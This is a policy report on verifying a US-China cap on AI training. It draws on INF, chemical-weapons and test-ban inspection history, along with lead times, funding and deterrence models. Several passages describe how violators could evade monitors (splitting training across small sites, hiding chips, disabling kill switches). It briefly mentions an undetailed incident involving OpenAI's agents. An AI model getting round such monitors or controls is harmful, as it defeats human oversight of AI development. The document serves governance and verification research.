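The figures in the first column depend on when one starts counting. Chemical weapons had been on the agenda in Geneva since 1968, according to a chronology hosted by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), but the count in the table starts in 1980, when the negotiators set up a working group. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, says the negotiations took 12 years, ending with the adoption of the text in September 1992. For the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the count starts with the first American draft.

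Ratification accounted for most of the convention's second delay. The convention could enter into force only 180 days after the 65th ratification. The inspectorate's spokesman told the Stanley Center that this could have happened in January 1995, but governments took two more years to complete their procedures.

Nuclear safeguards, by contrast, were delayed mostly by negotiations over access, since the IAEA already employed inspectors and knew how to account for uranium. The Non-Proliferation Treaty required each state to conclude a separate agreement with the IAEA, and Finland's was the first to enter into force, in February 1972. West Germany and several of its neighbours already had inspectors from Euratom, the European nuclear agency, and they held back until they had settled how the two inspectorates would share the work. Their agreement entered into force only in February 1977.

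### Why INF inspections began so quickly

American inspectors landed in Moscow less than seven months after the US and Soviet leaders signed the INF Treaty, but much of the slow work came before the signing. According to the US Department of Defense, the Soviet delegation walked out in November 1983 and talks did not resume until March 1985. The Soviet Union accepted on-site verification in principle in October 1986. The United States presented a draft with comprehensive verification rules in March 1987, 16 months before the first inspection.

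The final text settled many details that could have caused disputes when inspectors arrived. It named the airports they could use and required an embassy official to meet each plane, according to another part of the history hosted by FAS. Inspectors came in teams of ten and had 130 sites to visit on the Soviet side and 31 on the American.

The United States also began preparing before it had an INF treaty. According to FAS's *Critical Months, Intense Preparations*, the president's national security adviser asked the military to plan an inspection agency while negotiators were still finishing the text. The agency opened on 8 February 1988 with 42 people in a vacant office at Coast Guard headquarters. By late May, 300 government employees had been practising for three months, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Teams Ready to Monitor Soviet INF Compliance*. Many early recruits had served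 in missile units or spoke Russian. An FAS chronology lists mock inspections at 31 American missile facilities that spring, then 133 real inspections on the Soviet side between 1 July and 29 August.

The task suited this kind of staff because missiles are large, the treaty banned a whole class of them, and inspectors mostly had to count and measure what they found.

INF verification was harder at Votkinsk, near the Urals, where a Soviet factory went on assembling a permitted missile that resembled a banned one. American inspectors watched the factory's gates from July 1988, but the X-ray system for looking inside the containers became operational only in March 1990, more than 20 months later. This is the part of the INF precedent closest to AI, because a data centre legally training models below the cap looks much like one that is breaking it.

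### Why the test-ban network is unfinished

Scientists had been planning and testing an international seismic network since 1976, so a lack of technology explains little of the delay. The test-ban treaty enters into force only when 44 named states have ratified it. CTBTO, the organisation building the network, reports in its *Background Document by the Provisional Technical Secretariat* (2025) that 35 have done so. The United States and China are among the nine that have not. The treaty requires the network to be ready when it enters into force, but nobody knows when that will be, so the builders have no firm deadline.

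The network is also a large construction project. CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) describes 321 stations and 16 laboratories in 89 countries, many of them in remote places. At the end of 2025, 293 stations had been certified and work on 13 had not started. Only 42 of the 89 host states had an agreement in force covering matters such as taxes and customs for the equipment. One Chinese station received its certificate in 2025, 29 years after China signed the treaty.

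The organisation has had about $3.1 billion since 1997, of which about 18% went to installing and upgrading stations. Much of the rest pays to run the system. Some of the equipment is already past its useful life, and monitors in AI data centres would probably need replacing sooner, because operators change their chips every few years.

An incomplete network can still be useful, as this one was when it detected North Korea's first nuclear test in 2006. But on-site inspections cannot begin until the treaty enters into force, so the states that signed in 1996 still have no right under it to inspect a suspicious site.

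### How much carries over to AI

A cap agreed by the United States and China would share the INF Treaty's most helpful feature: only two governments would have to ratify it, and each could send its own inspectors. Large data centres are also easier to reach than many test-ban stations, and they already have power and network connections.

Most of the sites would belong to companies. The INF Treaty offers a small precedent, since Soviet inspectors monitored a private company's rocket-motor plant in Utah around the clock. The Chemical Weapons Convention is a better one, because it covers an industry with lawful products and trade secrets. Its inspectors compare a plant's orders, production records and shipments with the plant's declarations, and they sign secrecy agreements. Checking a cloud company's declarations would be similar work. But the convention had to satisfy far more governments,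 so its 12 years of negotiation are probably a poor guide to how long a deal between two governments would take.

The INF inspectors' ability to see a violation carries over least, because chips look the same whatever they compute. The 16 months from draft to inspection are therefore a reasonable guide for chip counts and visits, but not for monitoring what the chips compute.

### Hiring and training the inspectors

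The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which enforces the Chemical Weapons Convention, is the best-documented case of an inspectorate that recruited internationally. The OPCW Preparatory Commission's *Final Report* (1997) shows that hiring was tied to ratification, with 123 posts available until the 65th state ratified and 106 more in the 180 days between then and the convention taking effect. Eighteen days before it took effect, only 175 of the 229 posts were filled. A separate group of 148 trainee inspectors had started their course in January 1997.

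Linking recruitment to ratification saved money during the years of waiting, but it left little time at the end and did not prevent waste. OPCW's *Recruitment of Inspector Trainees for Training Group B* (1997) reports that 25 of the 146 people on the course came from states that had not ratified, and the organisation could appoint only citizens of states that had. It appointed 110 inspectors and 4 assistants, and immediately decided that it needed at least 90 more.

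Judging by that second group, one intake takes about a year. The OPCW advertised the posts in May 1997, planned to start training in January 1998 and allowed about 20 weeks for the course. In January 1998 it had 79 trainees on the course, 11 short of its minimum (OPCW, 1998), partly because it wanted experienced people. A junior chemical industry inspector needed at least six years of practical work in a plant.

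For AI, the staff shortage depends on the job. Data centres employ many technicians who could learn to count chips, check seals and trace cables, much as missile crews learned to inspect missiles. Verification specialists are far scarcer. IFP estimates that barely 50 people in the world work on the technical side, and they would be needed for research, testing and training at the same time. Many of the others who understand large training runs work for the companies under inspection or their competitors, so an inspectorate would need rules on who may inspect whom and what inspectors may do afterwards.

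### Who pays, and what companies stand to gain

Past inspectorates cost little by the standards of the AI industry. The American INF agency expected to spend $82.9 million in 1988. The OPCW's 1997 budget was nearly $45 million, two-thirds of it for verification, according to the Arms Control Association. Cankaya hopes a retrofit would cost only 1% as much as the equipment it monitors. Even at that rate, retrofitting a single $9.3 billion data centre would cost $93 million, more than the INF agency's 1988 budget before adjusting for inflation.

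Funding is the harder problem, because nobody has much reason to pay first. A developer benefits if a rule it must follow also binds its rivals, but it gains nothing from being the only one with monitors. IFP thinks most of the technology is too far from being a product for industry to develop on its own, so it proposes a consortium led jointly by industry and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Commerce Department. Governments and philanthropists would fund research and prizes, and companies would lend hardware. The loans matter because one rack of current AI chips can cost over $3 million, and a good test cluster can cost tens of millions.

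Chipmakers have the weakest incentive to cooperate, because they would have to give up engineers' time and might lose foreign customers. In return, a government can mainly offer the easier access to export markets that CNAS suggested. Cloud companies could easily share their existing records, but taps would interrupt their service and let outsiders near customers' data.

Harack expects companies to gain more than this suggests. One set of verification tools could prove compliance with customers' contracts, national laws and international agreements, instead of a separate audit for each. Companies also all benefit from preventing a disaster at a competitor, which could lead to restrictions on all of them. Harack describes a demonstration in which Anthropic, the UK's AI Security Institute and the nonprofit OpenMined inspected code together, then ran it on private data without showing each other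 the data. If this works at scale, it would reduce one of the main drawbacks of cooperating. However, Harack would not rely on the current technology to protect state secrets.

### The July 2026 request

On 28 July 2026, employees of the main AI developers asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They worried that AI systems would soon do most AI research themselves. The blogger Zvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, reports 1,224 signatories and stresses that they asked for preparation, not for a slowdown now. IFP later counted more than 1,300.

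The request came a week after OpenAI disclosed what its agents had done. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the incident had forced the company to pause its model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Companies had also seen that a government without such tools could act abruptly. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that officials had made OpenAI delay the full release of one of its models. A developer that could prove what its systems were doing might hope for narrower orders.

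The request is an encouraging but limited sign of cooperation, because the employees who signed it cannot commit their companies to open a data centre or lend a rack of chips. It also does not specify exactly what to verify. Amodo, which builds verification equipment and so has an interest in the answer, says it needs companies and governments to decide which claims matter most, because some tools can check only one kind of claim. Until they decide, engineers can develop components but may have to guess at the design of the whole system.

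### Where the US-China talks stand

The United States and China have a forum for discussing AI but no draft agreement. In September 2026 they announced a dialogue on AI, along with the incident-reporting channel mentioned earlier. After meeting Xi Jinping in November, Trump said they agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed, but gave no details. The understanding on military decisions that Bessent described did not appear in any written statement from the talks. IFP recommends that Washington use the dialogue to prepare verification measures. This would be a modest start, because neither side would have to accept a limit first.

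The INF dates can give a rough idea of how soon inspections could begin. If the two governments opened formal talks on a cap in January 2027 and matched the pace of the INF talks that resumed in 1985, they would sign a treaty around October 2029. It would enter into force in April 2030, and inspectors would arrive in May. If the governments somehow had a full draft in January 2027, as the Americans did in March 1987, inspectors could arrive in May 2028.

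The retrofit in the earlier example takes 30 months of pilots and trials, followed by three months of installation. If this work also began in January 2027, the trials would be over before the signature, and the first large site could have working monitors by July 2030. If nobody paid for the work until the governments signed, the monitors would not be ready until July 2032. Waiting for a treaty before funding the engineering would therefore delay the monitors by two years, and a faster negotiation would only lengthen the gap between having inspectors and having monitors.

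### Would a crisis speed things up?

Some people expect a serious accident to remove most of these delays, and they are partly right. The July incident led over a thousand insiders to make a public request within a week, and governments have already shown that they can use existing powers to halt a model's release. A frightened legislature could pass a law or ratify a treaty in days. It could also fund an inspectorate and lend it staff from the armed forces, much as the United States did in 1988.

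Pressure can also stop talks before it helps them. The Soviets walked out of negotiations in 1983 as American missiles began to arrive in Western Europe, and the two sides took more than 15 months to resume talks. The history from FAS credits both those deployments and Mikhail Gorbachev's rise to power with reviving the negotiations.

The more serious objection is that fear does not make trials of monitors any shorter or undiscovered flaws any easier to find. Harack and colleagues judge that states could already verify an agreement to pool AI resources and, within limits, one to share knowledge of AI risks, but not rules on data-centre computing. In a crisis, governments would probably most want a scheme to detect and respond to AI emergencies. Harack and colleagues think states could not verify such a scheme today, and only "maybe" could after five years of serious effort.

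IFP accepts that governments may seek a deal before the tools are ready. Intelligence agencies would then have to do much of the checking, and the parties might fall back on mass inspections or shutting down data centres. A shutdown is easier to verify than a cap, since an idle site draws little power, but it would also stop all lawful work. IFP also fears badly designed laws, such as a general ban on new data centres.

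The United States began Project Vela, a research programme on detecting nuclear tests, in 1959. In 1963, less than a year after the Cuban missile crisis, the superpowers banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The first Vela satellites were ready to launch within days of the treaty's entry into force. The crisis may have hastened the treaty, but the satellites were ready because the research had started four years earlier.

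In 1974 the same two governments signed a treaty limiting underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. Like a cap on training, it limited a size that outsiders could measure only roughly, and in the 1980s the United States accused the Soviet Union of exceeding it. The treaty entered into force only in December 1990, 16 years after it was signed, when the two sides had measured each other's explosions on site in a joint experiment and negotiated new inspection rules.

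## Which measures to start first

Governments that may one day want a cap on AI training have to fund research on verification before they know whether there will be an agreement, as the United States did with the Vela satellites. They cannot research every measure at once, if only because so few people work on the technical side of verification.

Each measure requires deciding when to start work on it and when to start relying on it. Inspections could come into use first and tamper-proof chips last. Work has to begin in nearly the reverse order, because the measures that take longest have to be started earliest.

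### Why slow measures may have to start first

The usual argument is that governments should use the measures that are ready and begin the slow ones now, for three reasons. First, lead times range from months for inspections to between four and eight years for features in new chips. Second, once the need is urgent, spending more cannot shorten the longer lead times much, because factories need time to make chips and older chips stay important for years. AI also shortens only some of the steps. Third, nobody knows when governments will need the results.

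Uncertainty about when verification will be needed is a reason to start every measure early, but it does not by itself justify starting the slow ones first. Suppose the need is equally likely to arise in any month of the next six years. A six-month measure begun today has a 92% chance of being ready in time, and a 54-month measure has a 25% chance. Delaying either one by a year lowers its chance by 17 percentage points.

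Which measures to start first depends on how much warning governments will have. If they can see the need coming a year ahead, they can wait until then to start the six-month measure and still have it in time, but not the 54-month one. Work on any measure that takes longer than the likely warning has to begin before anyone knows whether governments will want it.

The warning could be short. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites experts whose median dates for AI automating its own research range from 2028 to 2033, or roughly one to seven years from now. Some advances also come suddenly. By one estimate the paper cites, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the operations needed for a given ability by a factor of seven, equal to about two years of average progress.

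Starting a measure also costs far less than using it everywhere, and a government that starts early can still stop after any step. A small team would need a few months to demonstrate the gateway in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026), whereas retrofitting one large data centre could cost $93 million.

The case for using the ready measures now is different, because some of what they record is hard to recover later. Starting a chip register in 2030 instead of 2027 would mean reconstructing three years of sales, including sales to shell companies that no longer exist, instead of following each new chip from the factory. If the world's total computing power doubles every ten months, chips sold in those three years would account for more than nine-tenths of it.

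### If the need arises in 36 months

The latest date on which work can start is

latest start = date of need − lead time.

Suppose governments need verification 36 months from now. The examples below are only rough matches for the lead times.

| Lead time | Example | Latest start | If work starts today |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6 months | Location checks, on the IAPS estimate | Month 30 | Ready 30 months early |
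| 18 months | A tamper-evident enclosure, if development goes fairly well | Month 18 | Ready 18 months early |
| 54 months | A chip feature with 18 months of design and three years to spread | 18 months ago | Ready 18 months late |

These dates leave no margin. If the 18-month measure took 27 months, its latest start would move from month 18 to month 9. Judging by the location checks, an overrun of that size would not be unusual. IAPS thought the checks could take six months, but 19 months after Senator Cotton introduced his bill, no law requires them yet.

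The chip feature takes 54 months, so even if work starts now it will arrive 18 months after it is needed, and a substitute will be needed for at least that long. A retrofit is the obvious candidate at large sites, but the one in the earlier example took 33 months to test and install, so work on it would have to start by month 3. The decision on the retrofit is therefore the most urgent in this example, and the location checks can wait.

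Whether the late measure is worth starting depends on how long the agreement is likely to last. Scher and colleagues want a halt that could last decades. Over that period, chips that needed fewer inspections would be valuable even if they arrived several years in. But the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years, and a feature that arrived 18 months into an agreement like that would have little time to be useful.

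### How growing computing power shortens the time to respond

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Gan (2026) considers a deadline that starts running only when an agreement takes effect. Gan models two countries that stop developing stronger AI for 36 months but keep installing chips and doing safety research. The leader is six months ahead. If the follower secretly resumes development on the first day, it needs 12 months to catch up, because it relies heavily on ideas that spread from the leader and has fewer left to copy as the gap narrows.

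Meanwhile, computing power doubles every six months. A follower that waits a year before cheating needs 8.6 months to catch up, and one that waits two years needs 5.7. The longer the follower waits, the less time the leader has to respond, even though neither country's AI has improved.

Monitoring has to make cheating unattractive within that time. Gan gives each country a payoff of 2.5 if both keep the agreement, 1.0 if they race, and 3.2 if it breaks out and the other side does not answer in time. If the other side catches the breakout in time, the result is a race. Let *p* be the chance of that. Cheating does not pay as long as

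1.0 × *p* + 3.2 × (1 − *p*) ≤ 2.5,

which means that *p* must be at least 32%. Achieving 32% in a shorter time takes more intensive monitoring, and that costs more. But neither country will spend more on monitoring than the 1.5 it gains by keeping the agreement instead of racing. At Gan's baseline price, this budget buys enough monitoring only while the response time is at least 6.9 months. The response time falls below that 18.9 months into the pause.

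Changing one assumption at a time can move the date a long way.

| Assumption | Last month in which cooperation is worth its cost |
| --- | --- |
| Baseline | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never worth it |
| The response takes two months to organise | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both sides also verify that they do the same safety research | 25.5 |
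| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | Never worth it |

The model stops applying at month 31.8, after which the 36-month pause would end before a cheat could catch up. Gan does not predict a collapse at that point.

Gan stresses that the inputs are illustrative, so the results are not forecasts of how long a treaty would last. The values Gan assigns to each country's survival and control are not based on evidence, and the leader's six-month advantage and the 12 months needed to close it are other people's judgements. Gan also assumes that a temporary lead is decisive. In the baseline, a follower that broke out at the start of the pause would overtake the leader temporarily, but the leader would still be first to build AI that surpasses top human experts.

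Deterrence in the model also gives little protection. If monitoring catches 32% of breakouts in time, the other 68% succeed. A government that feared losing a war to a secret AI model would want much better odds, and Gan's budget would then run out sooner.

The direction of the effects is more believable than the dates. Every month spent confirming an alarm or organising a response reduces the time available, which also shrinks as chips accumulate. Lower monitoring costs make an agreement last longer. This supports Harack and colleagues' view that research done now can improve the prospects of later agreements by reducing their cost and the security concerns they raise.

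This makes late monitors look especially bad. In the earlier timetable, governments that funded the retrofit only after signing a treaty got working monitors 27 months after the treaty entered into force. On Gan's baseline numbers, the treaty would have stopped being worthwhile eight months before the monitors were working.

### Deadlines before an agreement

Time is also limited for controlling chips, which is easiest while few companies make them. Ansari expects that period to end between about 2032 and 2036. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* describes a plan that relies heavily on this concentration. The United States and China would tell the few chip designers and factories to supply only licensed customers, and would send auditors to make sure they did. That instruction would no longer be enough if there were many more factories, some of them in countries outside the agreement.

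Scher and colleagues add that chips spread more widely the longer verification is delayed. They think that large secret state-run AI facilities probably do not exist yet, but that governments may build them as they recognize the stakes. An inventory taken before then would be more complete.

Better algorithms weaken any fixed cap. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the operations needed to reach a given ability fall by a factor of three each year. If that continues, a developer three years from now will need 3.7×10²⁵ operations to do what takes 10²⁷ today. A run that would take 100,000 H100s ten months today would then need about 3,700 H100s for the same ten months. That is well below 10,000 chips, the size at which satellites can find most sites.

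Satellite images therefore become less useful each year, while a register of chips loses usefulness more slowly because it does not depend on the size of the building. The parties could lower the cap every year to keep up, but they would then have to monitor more and smaller sites. Scher and colleagues warn that consumer computers would eventually become dangerous. They doubt that anyone could monitor these computers and think it would be wrong to try.

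Decentralised training has a similar effect. Twenty groups of chips each trained their own copy of the model Covenant-72B and exchanged heavily compressed updates only every 30 steps. The model was far below the frontier, and nobody has shown that the method works as well with thousands of groups. If it does, a violator could divide a forbidden run among sites that each look too small to matter, and inspectors would have to visit many more of them.

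The last of these deadlines is the training of a dangerous model. Until then, a rule on training may be enough. Afterwards, as Scher and colleagues point out, governments also have to control how people run the model, which requires more intrusive checks. The retrofits that are furthest along would then be less useful, because proof that a site only runs finished models doesn't help if one of those models is dangerous.

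None of these deadlines has a firm date. The threefold figure is a historical average, and Scher and colleagues cite it to support a halt they already favour. But all five are reasons to begin sooner, and together they suggest that the measures available today will be less useful in five years even if nobody tries to evade them.

### The sequences others have proposed

Published proposals differ most in what they would do before there is an agreement. CNAS would begin with firmware licences on exported chips, which one government can introduce alone. IFP would begin with research and the existing US-China dialogue. Both approaches face smaller political obstacles because they do not require anyone to accept a limit on training at the start, but neither would by itself show that a rival was restraining its training.

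Scher and colleagues work backwards from a much stricter final agreement, which would forbid training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for those above 10²². Because there is no political will for this yet, they propose building up to it in stages, starting with measures that increase transparency and confidence.

Governments that want a cap of 10²⁴ operations instead of 10²⁷ need to start looking for chips much earlier, and to look in far smaller places. Under the lower cap, any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s would take about five years to reach 10²⁴ operations. Under a cap of 10²⁷, the threshold could be 16,000 H100s and still allow the same five years.

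Scher and colleagues would give inspectors continuing physical access to the chips once the chips have been found. Tamper-resistant features inside the chips would come later, to reduce the number of inspections and permit more kinds of work. This order of use is sensible, but if the features take 3.7 to 7.9 years to design and spread, as Petrie and Aarne's figures imply, chipmakers would have to start well before inspections became a burden.

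The most detailed sequence is Plan A, which the forecasting group AI Futures Project published in July 2026. The group's *AI 2040* recommends it through a story in which the United States and China delay superintelligence (AI much more capable than any human) from 2030 to 2040. In Gan's summary, the two countries reach their agreement in 2029, pause in 2035 when AI matches top human experts, and resume in 2040.

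Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the plan, describes it on Astral Codex Ten. Under the plan, the two countries first take joint control of the supply of new chips, then locate the existing ones, and then move nearly all of them into data centres that each side can audit. Companies keep training models there under a capability ceiling that both countries raise together.

The AI Futures Project estimates that the two countries could find 98.5% of existing chips. The remaining 1.5% would be about 300,000 of the 20.2 million frontier chips that Epoch AI counts. If each matched an H100 and one party had them all, the chips could perform 10²⁷ operations in a little over three months. The project instead considers how long the hidden chips would need to give their owner a decisive advantage, and calculates that it would take more than a decade. The same search could therefore be good enough for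 Plan A but far too weak for a cap of 10²⁷ operations.

Alexander writes that the monitoring technology would take one to two years to develop. He has an interest in the subject, having recommended grants to organisations that are developing it. His estimate may be realistic for working equipment, but it is shorter than the 33 months in the earlier retrofit example, which included a trial on several thousand chips. Amodo has also rated several necessary parts as "not on track". If the 33-month retrofit began in January 2027 and nothing went wrong, the first large site would be ready in October 2029. For an agreement in 2029, governments or donors would therefore have to commit to this slower timetable almost immediately.

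People working on the details agree on starting with retrofits that can confirm a site does only inference. The follow-up research list for *Plan A* puts these first in its verification section, and Cankaya recommends demonstrating one as the first pilot. Cankaya also wants somebody to check whether factories could make enough taps and optical switches in the time available. That check would cost little and could rule out some designs before anyone worked on them for years.

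### Weak checks and false confidence

One objection to using the ready measures now is that governments may trust them too much. Suppose a government thinks there is a 20% chance that its rival is cheating, and has a check that would catch 30% of violations and never raises a false alarm. After a year without an alarm, the chance of cheating is still about 15%. If the check caught 90% of violations, the chance would be about 2%, but in both cases an official would report that inspectors found no violations.

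A government that relaxed because it had the weaker check could end up worse off than if it had done nothing. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* warns that an ineffective pause may use up the political will for a better one and give away a lead over competitors, while the number of chips in the world keeps rising. It still says that a simple slowdown is probably better than none.

The best reply is to state in advance how often each check would miss a violation, and to adopt only rules that would still work at that rate. This works for chip counts and power meters, because their error rates are measurable. It works less well for interviews and whistleblowers, because nobody can predict how many violations they would reveal.

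Even weak checks can have some value. In Gan's example, a 32% chance of being caught is enough to deter cheating. Early inspections would also show how often honest sites have missing chips or unexplained gaps in their records, which the parties need to know before they treat either as evidence of a breach.

### Abuse of built-in controls

A chip with built-in verification may also allow whoever holds its keys to shut it down, and they could use that power for other purposes. China's accusations over Nvidia's H20 show that governments already worry about this. Inside a country, a register of chips and close supervision of AI researchers would help a government that wanted to control its critics.

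Scher and colleagues acknowledge that parts of their agreement could serve authoritarian ends, but argue that the present course is worse because it could leave between one and ten people in control of superintelligence. They would also narrowly limit the inspectors' authority and require several countries to share control. The comparison will persuade readers who expect superintelligence soon, but those who doubt it is coming have less reason to accept a definite increase in surveillance to avoid it.

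One reply that does not depend on superintelligence is that governments can start with features that report and delay features that disable chips until they agree on who controls them. Chipmakers could include the disabling circuits and leave them off, but attackers could still target them, and foreign buyers would have to trust that they were off. Settling who controls the keys during design, with shared approval like FlexHEG's, would be more convincing than promising to settle it later.

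Controls could also spread to ordinary people. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten feared that Plan A would make it impossible ever to buy a useful home computer again. Another pointed out that the plan considers such restrictions only if consumer demand for computing power grows rapidly. That condition limits the risk, but algorithmic progress could make the same restrictions tempting even if demand doesn't grow.

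### Chips that accumulate during a pause

Plan A lets the number of chips grow while restricting software improvements. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, by Tom Davidson, argues that this makes a collapse of the agreement more dangerous. Computing power would grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase makes an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems rapidly build better successors, about five times faster. If the agreement failed in 2033, the explosion would be about 25 times faster than without the extra chips, and a year's progress could take two weeks. If it failed in 2040, the explosion would be about 600 times faster, and the same progress could take about a day.

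Gan's model has the same mechanism, with a smaller effect. Plan A might also shorten the response time by making the two countries more alike. China would hold 20% of the world's computing power in 2040 and America 35%, by Davidson's account, and both would have access to the same published algorithms. In Gan's model, a follower at the start of the pause catches up in 4.4 months instead of 12 if it has as much computing power as the leader.

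According to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Plan A would have each country either hold kill switches for the other's new chips or build its own new data centres in a third country, with American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada. If one side broke the agreement, the other could destroy those data centres without attacking the violator's homeland.

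Davidson doubts that this would work. The parties might need several days to detect a breach, and by then the cheat could have copied its new models elsewhere. They might also fail to destroy the data centres quickly if the cheat had disabled the kill switches or sent troops to defend the sites.

His greatest worry is that they would choose not to, because a state that destroyed its rival's data centres would expect to lose its own in return. In nuclear deterrence, fear of retaliation discourages the first attack, but here it would discourage the punishment that is supposed to deter cheating. To keep the cheat from quickly replacing what it lost, the parties would also have to destroy chip factories and much of the new industry that AI had built, so the losses would be enormous.

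Letting chips accumulate therefore raises the standard verification must meet. Gan's baseline leaves months for detection and response. Scher and colleagues' draft gives an accused state five days to explain itself, half the time the Chemical Weapons Convention allows. Even five days would be far too long if a year's progress took one day. Monitors that work in minutes exist so far only in small tests and simulations. Nobody has published a lead time for a system that could detect, confirm and respond to a breach within hours.

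Davidson leans towards the opposite order, in which governments first stop the growth in chips and factories and let software improve slowly, because this choice is easier to reverse. If it turned out to be a mistake, governments could allow more chips, but if they had allowed too many, they would find it very hard to destroy them. He is unsure which order is safer overall, because software improvements leak to hidden projects more easily than chips do. Larger models whose reasoning people can read may also be safer than smaller ones that reach the same ability by less transparent methods.

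On verification grounds alone, stopping chip growth looks like the better first rule. Inspectors can watch a few large factories with existing methods, while a limit on software requires checks inside data centres or on researchers. However, a freeze would keep old chips in use for longer, a drawback Davidson does not discuss. Allowing one-for-one replacement would help only if chips with verification features were ready when the freeze began, which is another reason to start designing those features early.

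### When feasibility decides the rule

Estimates of lead time can distort policy by favoring limits that are easy to verify. A cap on operations is attractive partly because inspectors can count chips and multiply. The UN Scientific Advisory Board lists the amount of computing power, its location and its division between training and inference among the things that states can verify now or soon. But governments mostly care about what a model can do, and the number of operations becomes a worse guide to that every year.

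Research is the clearest case of something important that is hard to measure, because no instrument can detect a new idea. Scher and colleagues would restrict work on better algorithms as well as large training runs, since limiting only one would let AI improve through the other. To detect violations, they would rely on intelligence, interviews and whistleblowers. This is easier because probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to such research. They would also let inspectors check that permitted training runs use only approved methods, because an unfamiliar method would be evidence of forbidden research.

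A ranking of measures by readiness would put most of this near the bottom or leave it out. Yet a rule that nobody can check is of little use between rivals. A reasonable compromise is for governments to commit now only to rules they can feasibly check, while also funding research on checks that don't yet look feasible. If they fund only the checks that already look feasible, the list of feasible rules won't grow.

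### Which rules each stage can support

Harack and colleagues find that states could verify some agreements with existing hardware, while others need large investments first. The table applies this distinction to the measures in this report. The times are rough estimates, counted from the decision to begin, and assume that the parties have agreed on access.

| Measures in use | When | Rules they can support |
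| --- | --- | --- |
| Declarations, chip counts, billing and utility records, satellite images | Months | Notice of large data centres and training runs; limits on new factories and very large sites; shutdown of named sites |
| Location checks, facility meters, seals, taps with rerun inference | Roughly 1 to 3 years | Chips stay at declared sites; named sites only run finished models |
| Signed records or rerun training on most relevant chips | About 4 to 8 years for new chip features; no schedule for exact reruns of training | A cap at sites that train models all the time |
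| Tamper-proof chips that enforce a limit | No credible date against a state | Limits that continue to hold after a state expels inspectors |

Governments could support a cap on training before the third stage if they accepted a blunter rule that allowed training only at designated sites with no more than 10,000 H100s each. They could use retrofits to confirm that every other large site does only inference. Even at its full rated speed, a designated site would need more than three years to reach 10²⁷ operations, or about half that time if it used a coarser number format. Inspectors would mainly have to count chips and check that the sites did not work together on one model, rather than measure how much training took place.

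This would severely restrict developers, who could no longer do most of the training that a cap of 10²⁷ operations is supposed to permit. At 40% of rated speed, a site with 10,000 H100s performs about 1.3×10²⁶ operations a year, roughly a quarter of what xAI used to train Grok 4. Governments that wanted a cap within three years would probably have to impose a limit this strict, while a cap that left ordinary frontier development alone would have to wait for monitors that can measure training.
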